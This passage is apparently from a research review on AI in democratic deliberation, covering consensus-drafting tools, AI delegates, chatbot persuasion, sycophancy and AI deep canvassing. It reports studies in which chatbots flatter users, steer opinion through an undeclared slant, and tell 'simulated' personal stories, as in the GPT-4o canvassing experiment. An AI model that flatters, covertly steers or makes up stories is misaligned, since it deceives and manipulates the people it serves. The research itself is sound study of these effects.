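Other design choices also reflect values. A language model wrote the discussion questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants therefore had no say over the agenda, although Palomo Hernández concedes that a public body using the system could let citizens choose the questions. Palomo Hernández also objects to a utilitarian idea of fairness, in which the system picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. That criticism fits a 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine, which combines rankings. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because they doubt that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and because people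 could gain influence by exaggerating how strong theirs are.

An equal vote is fair only if the system predicts everyone's vote equally well. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The 2026 assessment suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. Participants might also misstate their opinions to influence the result, and nobody yet knows how well this tactic would work.

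The experiments only tested groups of up to five people. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from so many people may produce short, bland statements.

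Some evidence supports this worry. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) compared ten ways of producing a joint statement from the same opinions, with language models as judges. The statements that best represented the participants were vague, while the most specific ones, which named who should do what, were less representative.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes giving participants more control over the text. Software would link each clause to the contributions behind it and test each link by regenerating the clause without that contribution. Participants could normally challenge three clauses per round, and people would have to ratify the final version. The system is still a blueprint, but it would let someone in the minority check whether an objection had changed the text.

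### Helping people talk to each other

AI can also support a conversation in which people answer each other directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, paired 1,574 supporters and opponents of gun regulation in the United States for online chats. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early LLM, offered one person three rewordings of certain messages before they were sent. The rewordings kept the political content but restated the partner's point, acknowledged that the partner could legitimately disagree, or were more polite. The sender could choose one, edit it or send the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

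The suggestions improved how people rated the conversation and made them more willing to respect opponents' views in general. The partner of the person with the assistant benefited most. As the researchers had predicted, opinions on gun policy didn't change. They had designed the assistant to improve political conversation without promoting either side.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the intended length. The researchers dealt with this by comparing chats of equal length, which assumes that the suggestions did not affect who stayed. Second, partners were responding partly to a machine's wording. Senders had to approve each message, but accepting a polite suggestion takes less effort than understanding an opponent, so their partners may have felt better understood than they were.

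More recent experiments have used LLMs to facilitate whole groups. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups selected the correct candidate 56.5% of the time with an AI facilitator and 32.6% of the time without one. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people worked in groups to divide money between charities. They preferred having the AI facilitator and felt more included, but they did not participate more equally or reach significantly more consensus. The facilitators also changed how groups allocated the money.

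The results may reflect a difference between the two tasks, since a group can find the correct answer to one by pooling what its members know, but there is no correct way to divide money between good causes. Most political questions involve both facts and values. The charity experiment is also a warning about freedom from manipulation, because people may like a facilitator that is steering them.

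In Dynamic Deliberation, a method from researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, people discuss an issue live in rounds. Between rounds, an AI drafts consensus statements for them to vote on and suggests what to discuss next, so that the group can build on emerging agreement. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper on a test of the method, reports that participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and that the conversations were more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. Unlike the Habermas Machine, this method lets people respond to each other after seeing a draft.

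Dynamic Deliberation is part of DELiberationIO, a platform that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab built with MIT GOV/LAB. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), users first consider a topic alone and then talk to an AI that asks about their views. They can also see how other users' opinions are distributed. In March 2025, the team began running deliberations on AI in education in Washington, D.C. On 15 July, the city used the platform at a public listening session on how government should use AI.

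The city's technology office said that session's main conclusion was that citizens want AI to facilitate their dealings with government. This is poor evidence of what the city's population wants, because people who attend a session on AI and use an AI platform there are probably more favourable to AI than other residents. The team described the session as a pilot, and a researcher at MIT GOV/LAB said they hoped to move on to higher-stakes policy questions.

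### Who would agree to take part?

A representative survey experiment in Germany suggests that people are less willing to join a deliberation when an AI, rather than a human, does tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and detecting disruption. They also expect the deliberation to be of lower quality. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) call this an "AI penalty" in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. In February 2025, they gave 1,850 people descriptions of six tasks each, randomly assigning three to an AI and three to humans.

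The penalty was smaller among people who saw AI as good for society and larger among those who saw it as risky. This could skew who joins a citizens' assembly. If people who distrust AI turn down the invitation, even a random sample will under-represent them, and the assembly will fail the test of equal voice. Organisers already struggle to recruit people with little interest in politics, and attitudes to AI would add a separate divide in who takes part.

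The respondents judged short descriptions, and experience may change their minds. Tessler and colleagues note that users of the Habermas Machine mostly liked the process and almost never felt pressured. But these users had already agreed to take part, so organisers can't learn from their satisfaction how to attract people who would refuse.

Some participants may also trust an AI mediator too much. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an argument by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that people may rate the Habermas Machine well because they think it is objective and do not understand its design choices. Explaining those choices would make the process more transparent but might make the system less popular.

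### AI delegates

All these systems still require people to read, write and return for another round. Some researchers have therefore proposed AI delegates, which would deliberate on people's behalf. On Habermolt, a public platform built by Low and colleagues to test this idea, an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join deliberations on its own, writing an opinion for the user, proposing joint statements and ranking those of other agents. The platform combines the agents' rankings using the Schulze method to choose a winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email flags a contribution that may misrepresent them.

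By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Opinions were more alike when agents worked only from their notes (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than when they first interviewed the user on the topic (0.649). Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of this difference is uncertain. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The pattern suggests that agents were partly expressing the language model's usual view of a topic instead of their users' views.

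Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have checked, since a delegate is meant to save people the time that checking takes.

Flechtner tested how well LLMs deliberate among themselves in 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. On a scale from 0 to 4 for qualities such as respect and justification, the AI discussions scored 2.94 and a human deliberative poll scored 2.98. But the agents' initial views were about a third as diverse as the human participants'.

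Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's reasons and conclusions fit together across a group. For each pair of participants, it compares how similar their reasons are with how similar their policy preferences are:

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two similarities

If two people's reasons correlate at 0.6 and their preferences at 0.4, the gap is 0.2 and the pair scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A group that disagrees can still score well if people who differ in their conclusions also differ in their reasons. Human assemblies gained 0.099 on this index. AI groups gained 0.029 when their instructions described good deliberation, and their scores fell on some ethically contested topics, such as Swiss healthcare reform. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the agents contrasting values drawn from real participants. This made their starting views more diverse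 than those of the humans, but the index did not improve.

These models were from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. A September 2026 study, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used a later model and found a different fault. Agents replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, with each agent starting from a real participant's answer. The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people had. Some of the difference arose because some people had said nothing, but a substantial gap remained in groups where everyone took part. High agreement also did not reliably indicate that a group had found the right answer.

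Even a perfectly accurate delegate would leave its user out of the discussion. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is meant to change people's preferences through an exchange of reasons, and that on Habermolt this exchange happens mostly between agents. A user might learn something by reading the winning statement, but when users edit an opinion, the platform has no way yet to distinguish a change of mind from a correction of the agent's mistake.

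## Ordinary chatbot discussions compared with deliberative polls

An ordinary chatbot can change the opinions of someone who talks politics with it, even though it has no instructions to mediate or persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared such changes with those in deliberative polls on the same questions to judge whether they are for the better. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction in both, but only the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together.

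### A procedure as the standard

Hewitt and colleagues judge the process by which a chatbot changes opinions. Their standard, set out by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, is that an AI's influence on a user should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same topic. A test that rewarded chatbots for leaving opinions alone would penalise some useful conversations, such as one in which a chatbot explains a complicated tax proposal and the user changes their mind for good reasons. A test that rewarded chatbots for moving people towards the right answer would need political opponents to agree on that answer, and they don't. People who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to make up one's mind about it.

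Deliberative polls serve as the comparison because they address three common worries about persuasive AI: that it favours one political side, that its influence has nothing to do with the truth, and that it bypasses people's own judgment. Participants are likely to meet facts and objections they had missed, and if they change their minds, they do so mostly for reasons they accept.

The argument depends on the assumptions that opinions in the polls changed mainly because of information, reflection and discussion, and that opinions in another random sample would have changed in much the same way. Neither is certain. If a poll's briefing leaves out a good argument, a chatbot that supplies it will change people's opinions differently from the poll and appear worse by comparison. For this reason, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat a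 zero or negative correlation as a warning that needs investigation. A divergence that benefits the company behind the model would be especially worrying.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The 65 proposals came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the two America in One Room polls on general policy and on climate. They covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and the design of AI chatbots. More than half were about chatbots, so the set is not representative of political issues. The researchers left out immigration and some other major issues because too much had changed since the last poll on them, and the polls they used will also go out of date.

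The 4,088 participants, all in the United States, each received one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest formed a control group that talked to the chatbot about travel. For the political discussions, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

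About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on the topic of chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction and don't subtract the change in the control group, so they don't measure how much the chatbot persuaded people.

For each proposal, the main test compared the average change in support after the chatbot conversations with the change in the polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both sets of proposals and held within each party. The control group did not show it, so the association seems to come from discussing the topic rather than from chatting with a machine.

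The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others. Hewitt and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since no single model had an unusual influence. But comparing the models wouldn't reveal any consideration that all six left out.

Even when chatbot discussions and deliberative polls shift opinions in the same direction, people may not have changed their minds in the same way. A chatbot could produce the same average shift as a poll by presenting only one side, or by giving bad arguments for a good conclusion. The researchers recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether users end up with true beliefs and whether models represent different views fairly.

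The researchers asked for opinions only just before and after the conversation, so it is also unknown how long the changes lasted. The effects of deliberative polls can fade too. Most of the changes in policy opinions in the first America in One Room poll had disappeared ten months later, so the comparison covers only immediate effects.

### Why the parties did not come closer together

In the polls, the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The standard deviation of all opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the conversations it rose by 0.11 for opinions on American political issues and by 0.10 for opinions on chatbots. The rise was statistically significant when the researchers compared answers before and after, but not when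 they compared it with the control group (p = 0.07). The chatbots therefore fairly clearly didn't bring the parties together, though whether they drove people apart is much less certain.

A chatbot can move average opinion exactly as much as a deliberative poll does without narrowing the gap between parties, so comparing only the averages would miss the difference. In an invented example with equal numbers in each party, Democrats start at 7 and Republicans at 3, so the average is 5 and the gap is 4. If a poll moves Republicans to 5 and leaves Democrats at 7, the average rises to 6 and the gap falls to 2. If a chatbot moves Democrats to 8 and Republicans to 4, the average also rises to 6, but the gap is still 4.

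Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, may be responsible. A person from the other party will often object to what someone says, while a sycophantic chatbot gives both Democrats and Republicans more reasons to think they were right.

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who had different political personas. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the persona. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show whether this behaviour changes people's opinions.

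Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested 3,285 people in three experiments for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that chatbots instructed to validate users made their political attitudes 2.68 points more extreme, while chatbots instructed to challenge them made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. But an ordinary chatbot with neither instruction didn't significantly increase extremity, and DeliberationBench used ordinary chatbots.

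*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the most direct test of what ordinary flattery does. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to their final choice. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who leaned towards a high answer moved down by 0.11 standard deviations and people who leaned towards a low one moved up by 0.10, which narrowed the gap between them by about 0.22.

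The researchers also told some chatbots to make users feel confident in their leaning. The supportive share rose to 77%, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Flattery does seem to push people apart, but an ordinary amount of it had less effect than useful information, which brought them closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push choices further apart.

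Most of these decisions were economic, and several had a correct answer. On a familiar party issue, people may already know the main arguments, so the chatbot would have less new information to offset the flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also provides some contrary evidence. It found that, in a reasoning task with no political content, an ordinary chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as a deliberately flattering one.

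Flattery therefore plausibly explains part of the DeliberationBench result, but probably not all of it. The polls also gave participants a balanced briefing, much more time, and a discussion with people from the other party who could respond to their arguments. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary how much the chatbot flatters people as they discuss the same 65 proposals.

### Chatbots told to moderate opinions

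If ordinary chatbots don't bring people together, developers could instruct them to try. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, told GPT-4o to move people towards the midpoint of a 7-point scale and gave it fact-checked arguments to use on each side. In the first experiment, 811 Americans had up to six minutes to talk with a chatbot about US support for Ukraine. Those who talked to the moderating chatbot ended up 0.39 scale points closer to the midpoint than the control group, or about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was still statistically significant a month later in a follow-up survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

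The control group also talked to a chatbot about Ukraine. Walter calls this chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make participants feel validated and leave more confident in their position. This could have made the moderating chatbot look more effective than it was. But the distance between liberals and conservatives didn't change in the control group, so the distortion may have been small.

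A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus, and with a plain list of the same arguments. All three groups moved towards the midpoint, with no significant difference between them. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but the list is far simpler to provide. This experiment had no untreated control group, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. Participants at the ends of the scale could only stay put or move inwards, so careless answering alone could have produced some of the apparent moderation.

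Someone also chooses a moderating chatbot's target position in advance, which makes the conversation persuasion rather than deliberation. The midpoint in the Ukraine experiment was to keep support at its current level, a policy that has supporters and critics. Walter concedes that people broadly agree on reducing polarisation until someone names the position they should move to. The human persuaders were also told not to reveal their goal, so that part of the experiment fails the test of freedom from manipulation.

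Another approach is to change how people see their opponents without changing their own position. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. At the start, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced this gap by 5.3 points compared with one from the participant's own party that agreed.

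A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them also reduced the gap, by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. This counts as lower polarisation, but it is hard to call it fairer treatment of opponents. Participants' positions on the issue barely moved in any condition, and the changes in warmth had disappeared when Kim and colleagues asked again at least four weeks later.

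### What people learn from chatbots

Discussion may not be the main way people use chatbots for politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed chatbot conversations and found that 89.5% of users' political messages involved seeking information, writing or working with documents. For these users, the accuracy of the chatbot's answers may matter more than how it behaves in a debate.

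In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimate that up to 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information before the 2024 general election. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. In the main trial, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the statements again.

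On the topics they had researched, both groups became more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones. The gains were nearly identical, and chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. In a separate trial, chatbots instructed to flatter or persuade did no worse than ordinary ones. This is reassuring about accuracy, but the study doesn't quite prove that chatbots and search are equivalent. On the study's statistical scale, the overall benefit of doing research was 0.26 and the estimated difference between the two tools was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range extends beyond what the researchers had defined in advance as negligible (−0.05 to 0.05), so a modest advantage for either tool remains possible.

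American results are similar. Taylor and Richey found in *AI chatbots and political learning* that people who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. A chatbot may do better when it draws on a trusted source. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which had access to California's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than voters who used an ordinary digital guide, and they were less overconfident.

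Learning can also shift political opinion. In the British trial, people moved towards progressive views on the topics they researched, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A shift to one side after a chatbot conversation therefore does not prove that the chatbot was biased.

### Chatbots with an undeclared slant

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of chatbot bias by controlling it. In the experiment, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, without knowing that it might be biased. They used it to learn about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and to get feedback on how they would divide a city's spare funds among four services.

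People generally moved towards the chatbot's side on both tasks, even when it opposed their own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These changes are measured from participants' first allocations, but most also differed significantly from the changes in the neutral group.

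The chatbots didn't need to argue openly. On the obscure topics, about 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. In the budget task, the slanted and neutral versions used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. For instance, the conservative version talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. This kind of slant is hard to resist because users have to notice what has been left out.

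About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias protected these users, but the sample was too small to rule out some protection, and the researchers measured only immediate effects. They had told the model which side to take, so it was probably more slanted than an ordinary chatbot.

A later experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), varied slant and flattery separately. People searched for information on ranked-choice voting with an AI slanted for or against it, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller effect. This fits the earlier experiments. Rathje and colleagues attribute the rise in extremity to one-sided facts rather than praise, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's data the balance of arguments predicted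 people's choices better than the flattering language did. Removing the flattery from a chatbot would therefore leave much of its power to steer opinion. DeliberationBench could detect such steering if it moved average opinion in the opposite direction from the polls, but would probably miss a slant that moved opinion in the same direction.

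## Deep canvassing, at the door and by AI

Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental conversation in which a canvasser and a voter exchange personal stories, usually about a group that many voters dislike or distrust. It is one of the few kinds of political persuasion whose effects researchers have found months later in ordinary life. But training canvassers and sending them door to door is slow, so several research teams have tested whether software can hold the conversation instead.

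### What happens at the door

The canvasser arrives unannounced, and the conversation lasts about ten minutes. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes four steps.

1. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion on a policy and what the voter sees as the considerations on each side.
2. They exchange stories. In a conversation about immigration, the canvasser talks about an immigrant they know, or about being one, and asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion.
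3. The canvasser asks questions that help the voter connect these stories to the policy, and doesn't criticise anything hostile the voter says.
4. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions, explains why they support the policy, and asks whether the voter's view has changed and why.

In an invented example, Nadia asks Walt whether people who came to the country illegally as children should get legal status. Walt says no, because they broke the rules. Nadia doesn't argue. She tells him about her school friend Luis, who found out at 17 that he had no papers, and asks whether anyone ever helped Walt when he needed it. Walt remembers a foreman who kept his job open while his wife was ill. "What did that mean to you?" Nadia asks. Walt says it saved their house, then adds that Luis never chose where he grew up. Nadia asks if that changes how he sees the policy.

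The canvasser hopes that voters will draw the new conclusion themselves and say it aloud. Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image, since changing their minds means admitting a mistake. A listener who doesn't judge them makes this less threatening. Stories are also harder to rebut than arguments. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but has no obvious reply to what happened to Luis.

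### The first sound evidence

In 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green that seemed to prove that the Los Angeles LGBT Center's method of canvassing voters on same-sex marriage worked. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found irregularities in its data while working on their own study of the Center's canvassing, according to *LA LGBT Center's canvassing conversations reduce transphobia, study finds* (2016). LaCour denied the accusations but said the original data no longer existed, and *Science* retracted the study in May 2015, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*.

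Broockman and Kalla published their own results in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and local campaigners feared a backlash. The researchers recruited 1,825 registered voters for a series of surveys that appeared unrelated to the canvassing, then randomly assigned households to a visit about either transgender people or recycling. The 56 canvassers, 15 of them transgender, reached 501 voters.

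The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treated group remained more accepting in every survey up to three months later. The conversations worked on both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

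The evidence on policy is weaker. In the first two follow-up surveys, the treated group was no more supportive of the anti-discrimination law than the control group. The researchers suspected that many people in the control group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the six-week survey onwards. The treated group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3, equivalent to 6 points on a 100-point scale. They registered the change before running that survey, but the policy result still depends on how they worded the question.

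They also showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By the three-month survey, the advertisement's effect had disappeared, but the treated group was still 0.30 points more supportive.

### Removing the stories

The Miami conversations combined stories, a definition, arguments and a friendly visitor, any of which could have changed people's minds. Kalla and Broockman later ran three experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, to test which parts mattered.

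They report effects as *d*, which expresses a difference between groups relative to how widely people's answers vary:

*d* = (treatment average − control average) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of answers, is 25 points on a 100-point scale, a *d* of 0.08 is a difference of 2 points. Psychologists usually call a *d* of around 0.2 small.

The first experiment took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Some voters had the full conversation about unauthorised immigrants. Others had a version with the same arguments and corrections but no exchange of stories, and a control group chatted briefly about another subject. The full conversation had an average effect of 0.08 across the follow-up surveys. Without the stories, the effect was 0.02, which is indistinguishable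 from zero.

This is good evidence that the stories matter, though the version without them was also shorter (5 minutes rather than 11). Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment, but concede the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

| Experiment | Voters reached, of those assigned | Effect (*d*) | Last follow-up |
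|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, 2015: transgender people, at the door | 501 of 1,825 (27%) | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Tennessee and California, 2018: immigrants, at the door | 2,374 of 7,870 (30%) | 0.08 with stories, 0.02 without | about 4.5 months |
| Four cities, 2016: transgender people, at the door | 1,858 of 8,456 (22%) | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Same four cities: transgender people, by phone | 2,637 of 13,767 (19%) | 0.04 | 1 month |

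The effects in the table are averages over everyone who answered the door or phone, including people who then refused to talk. Among those who began the full conversation about immigrants, the estimated effect was 0.12.

That conversation also had lasting effects. Its effect on policy views was 0.11 after a week and 0.08 after three to six months, so nearly three-quarters of it remained. People in the treated group strongly supported 33% of the inclusive policies, compared with 29% in the control group. The effect on prejudice fell from 0.07 to 0.05, and the later figure is not quite statistically significant. The effects lasted much longer than those of the television advertisements that Kalla and Broockman tested on the same subjects.

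Deep canvassing is limited by how few people it reaches. If canvassers reach 30% of the people on their list and the average effect on those people is 0.08, the average over the whole list is 0.3 × 0.08, or 0.024. The list was also unusually promising, because everyone on it had answered a postal invitation to take a survey. In the immigration experiment, only 7,870 of 217,600 voters did so. Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need very many conversations to shift public opinion or an election result.

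### Whose story matters

Dave Fleischer, who led the Los Angeles canvassing, believed the voter's own story was the important one. He told The Assembly that people his team called back six to nine months later remembered what they themselves had said and that the canvassers had been nice, but not the canvasser's story.

The experiment at doors in four cities suggests otherwise. Some of its canvassers showed voters a video in which a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet. They discussed it without judging the voter, and neither told personal stories nor asked for any. This was about as effective as a conversation that used both the video and personal stories (*d* = 0.08 for each).

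A later study, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), tested different kinds of story separately and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. It is less clear why this works. The study found that such stories also changed several attitudes that might lead to lower prejudice. But *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses the study to show that explaining an effect through such changes depends on hidden assumptions. For example, a story might make people more empathetic and less prejudiced without the empathy causing the drop in prejudice.

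If perspective-getting is enough, an AI has a better chance of succeeding at deep canvassing, because it can recount someone else's experiences even though it has none of its own.

### An AI canvasser on immigration

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an LLM about either immigration or smartphones. Immediately afterward, the immigration group was less prejudiced (*d* = −0.12) and more supportive of pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14).

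These figures are slightly larger than those from doorstep canvassing, but the two are hard to compare. Participants in the AI experiment had agreed to take part in an online study and answered questions about immigration right after a chat about it, when the pressure to give the expected answer was strongest. Canvassed voters answered days later, in a survey that seemed unrelated to the visit. The AI experiment also included no human canvassers, whereas *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did compare AI with professional canvassers.

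Prejudice was still lower five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, but it is hard to say how much of the effect lasted. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that 30% to 40% of the effect remained for both prejudice and policy support. The newer version reports that prejudice was 2.56 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale, and its summary mentions no lasting effect on policy support.

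The two versions are hard to reconcile. The standard deviation on a 100-point scale cannot be much more than 50, so if both figures come from the same scale, the immediate effect of 0.12 standard deviations was at most about 6 points, and the later effect of 2.56 points was more than 40% of it. With a more typical standard deviation of 25, the immediate effect would be 3 points and retention about 85%. The researchers presumably analysed the follow-up differently in the two versions. The evidence that prejudice stayed lower is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much lower it stayed.

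The researchers also used an LLM to code the transcripts and see which exchanges predicted a change of opinion. The best predictor was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information didn't predict change.

This matches the doorstep experiment, in which arguments without stories had no effect, but it is weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned to hear a story. People who readily admit they have no experience of a subject may be easier to persuade. A prompt based on deep canvassing also performed poorly in the large British experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

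### Two chatbots on transgender rights

Older, simpler software has also had some success. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted human canvassers' scripts for a messaging agent that talked to people about transgender prejudice. The agent detected the topic of each message and replied with a prewritten message giving relevant information or another person's experience. The study ran on Facebook Messenger in spring 2023 and collected more than 5,000 survey responses, according to the University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments*. Attitudes improved even though participants knew they were talking to a chatbot.

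The effect was statistically significant after adjustments, but the two groups dropped out at different rates. If people who dislike the conversation leave it, those who remain will look more tolerant than the control group even if nobody has changed their mind. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore calculated how large or small the effect could be under different assumptions about the people who left, and the range included zero.

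In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had the same trouble with a newer model. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. The model's instructions combined steps from deep canvassing with moral matching, which is framing a case around values the listener holds, such as fairness, loyalty or respect for authority. Participants had filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each chat lasted about six exchanges.

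Warmth towards transgender people rose by 4 to 5 points out of 100, and agreement with statements supporting their rights rose by about 0.1 standard deviations. But 12.2% of the treatment group dropped out before answering, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under the worst assumptions about who dropped out, only the effect on willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, stayed above zero.

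A week later, Crabtree and colleagues could no longer reliably distinguish the effects from zero and concluded that they had faded. The decline is clearest for willingness to act, where the most heavily adjusted estimate fell from 0.23 to 0.04. The effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7. The estimated effect on agreement with the statements hardly changed, from 0.088 to 0.087, but more than half the participants had not returned, so the later estimate was too uncertain to show whether the effect had lasted or faded.

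The chatbot only partly succeeded in matching its framing to each participant's moral values. Fairness was its main theme in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant valued most. Warmth rose more when the framing fitted the participant better, but this is a correlation, and the experiment had no version without matching.

Broockman offers one reason why the effects of a human visit might last longer. He suggested to the Stanford Graduate School of Business that many people hold political opinions only superficially, and that a friendly conversation at the door is rare enough to make them feel they have really decided something. If so, chatbots may be at a disadvantage, because people can talk to one at any time.

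### Can an AI exchange stories honestly?

The campaigners who developed the immigration conversations define deep canvassing by its "two-way, vulnerable story-sharing". In the Immigration Strategic Messaging Project's *Deep Canvass Deep Change* (2019), they also say they want to win over conflicted voters "without hiding who we are or what we believe". A canvasser who tells a stranger about being undocumented takes a risk. An AI has no such past to share and risks nothing, so it can't take part in this kind of two-way exchange.

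Crabtree and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to build understanding through shared values or "personal stories (simulated)". In one sample conversation, the chatbot includes itself among "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness". In another, it mentions a mother who grew closer to her transgender son by supporting him, and the participant has no way to tell whether she exists.

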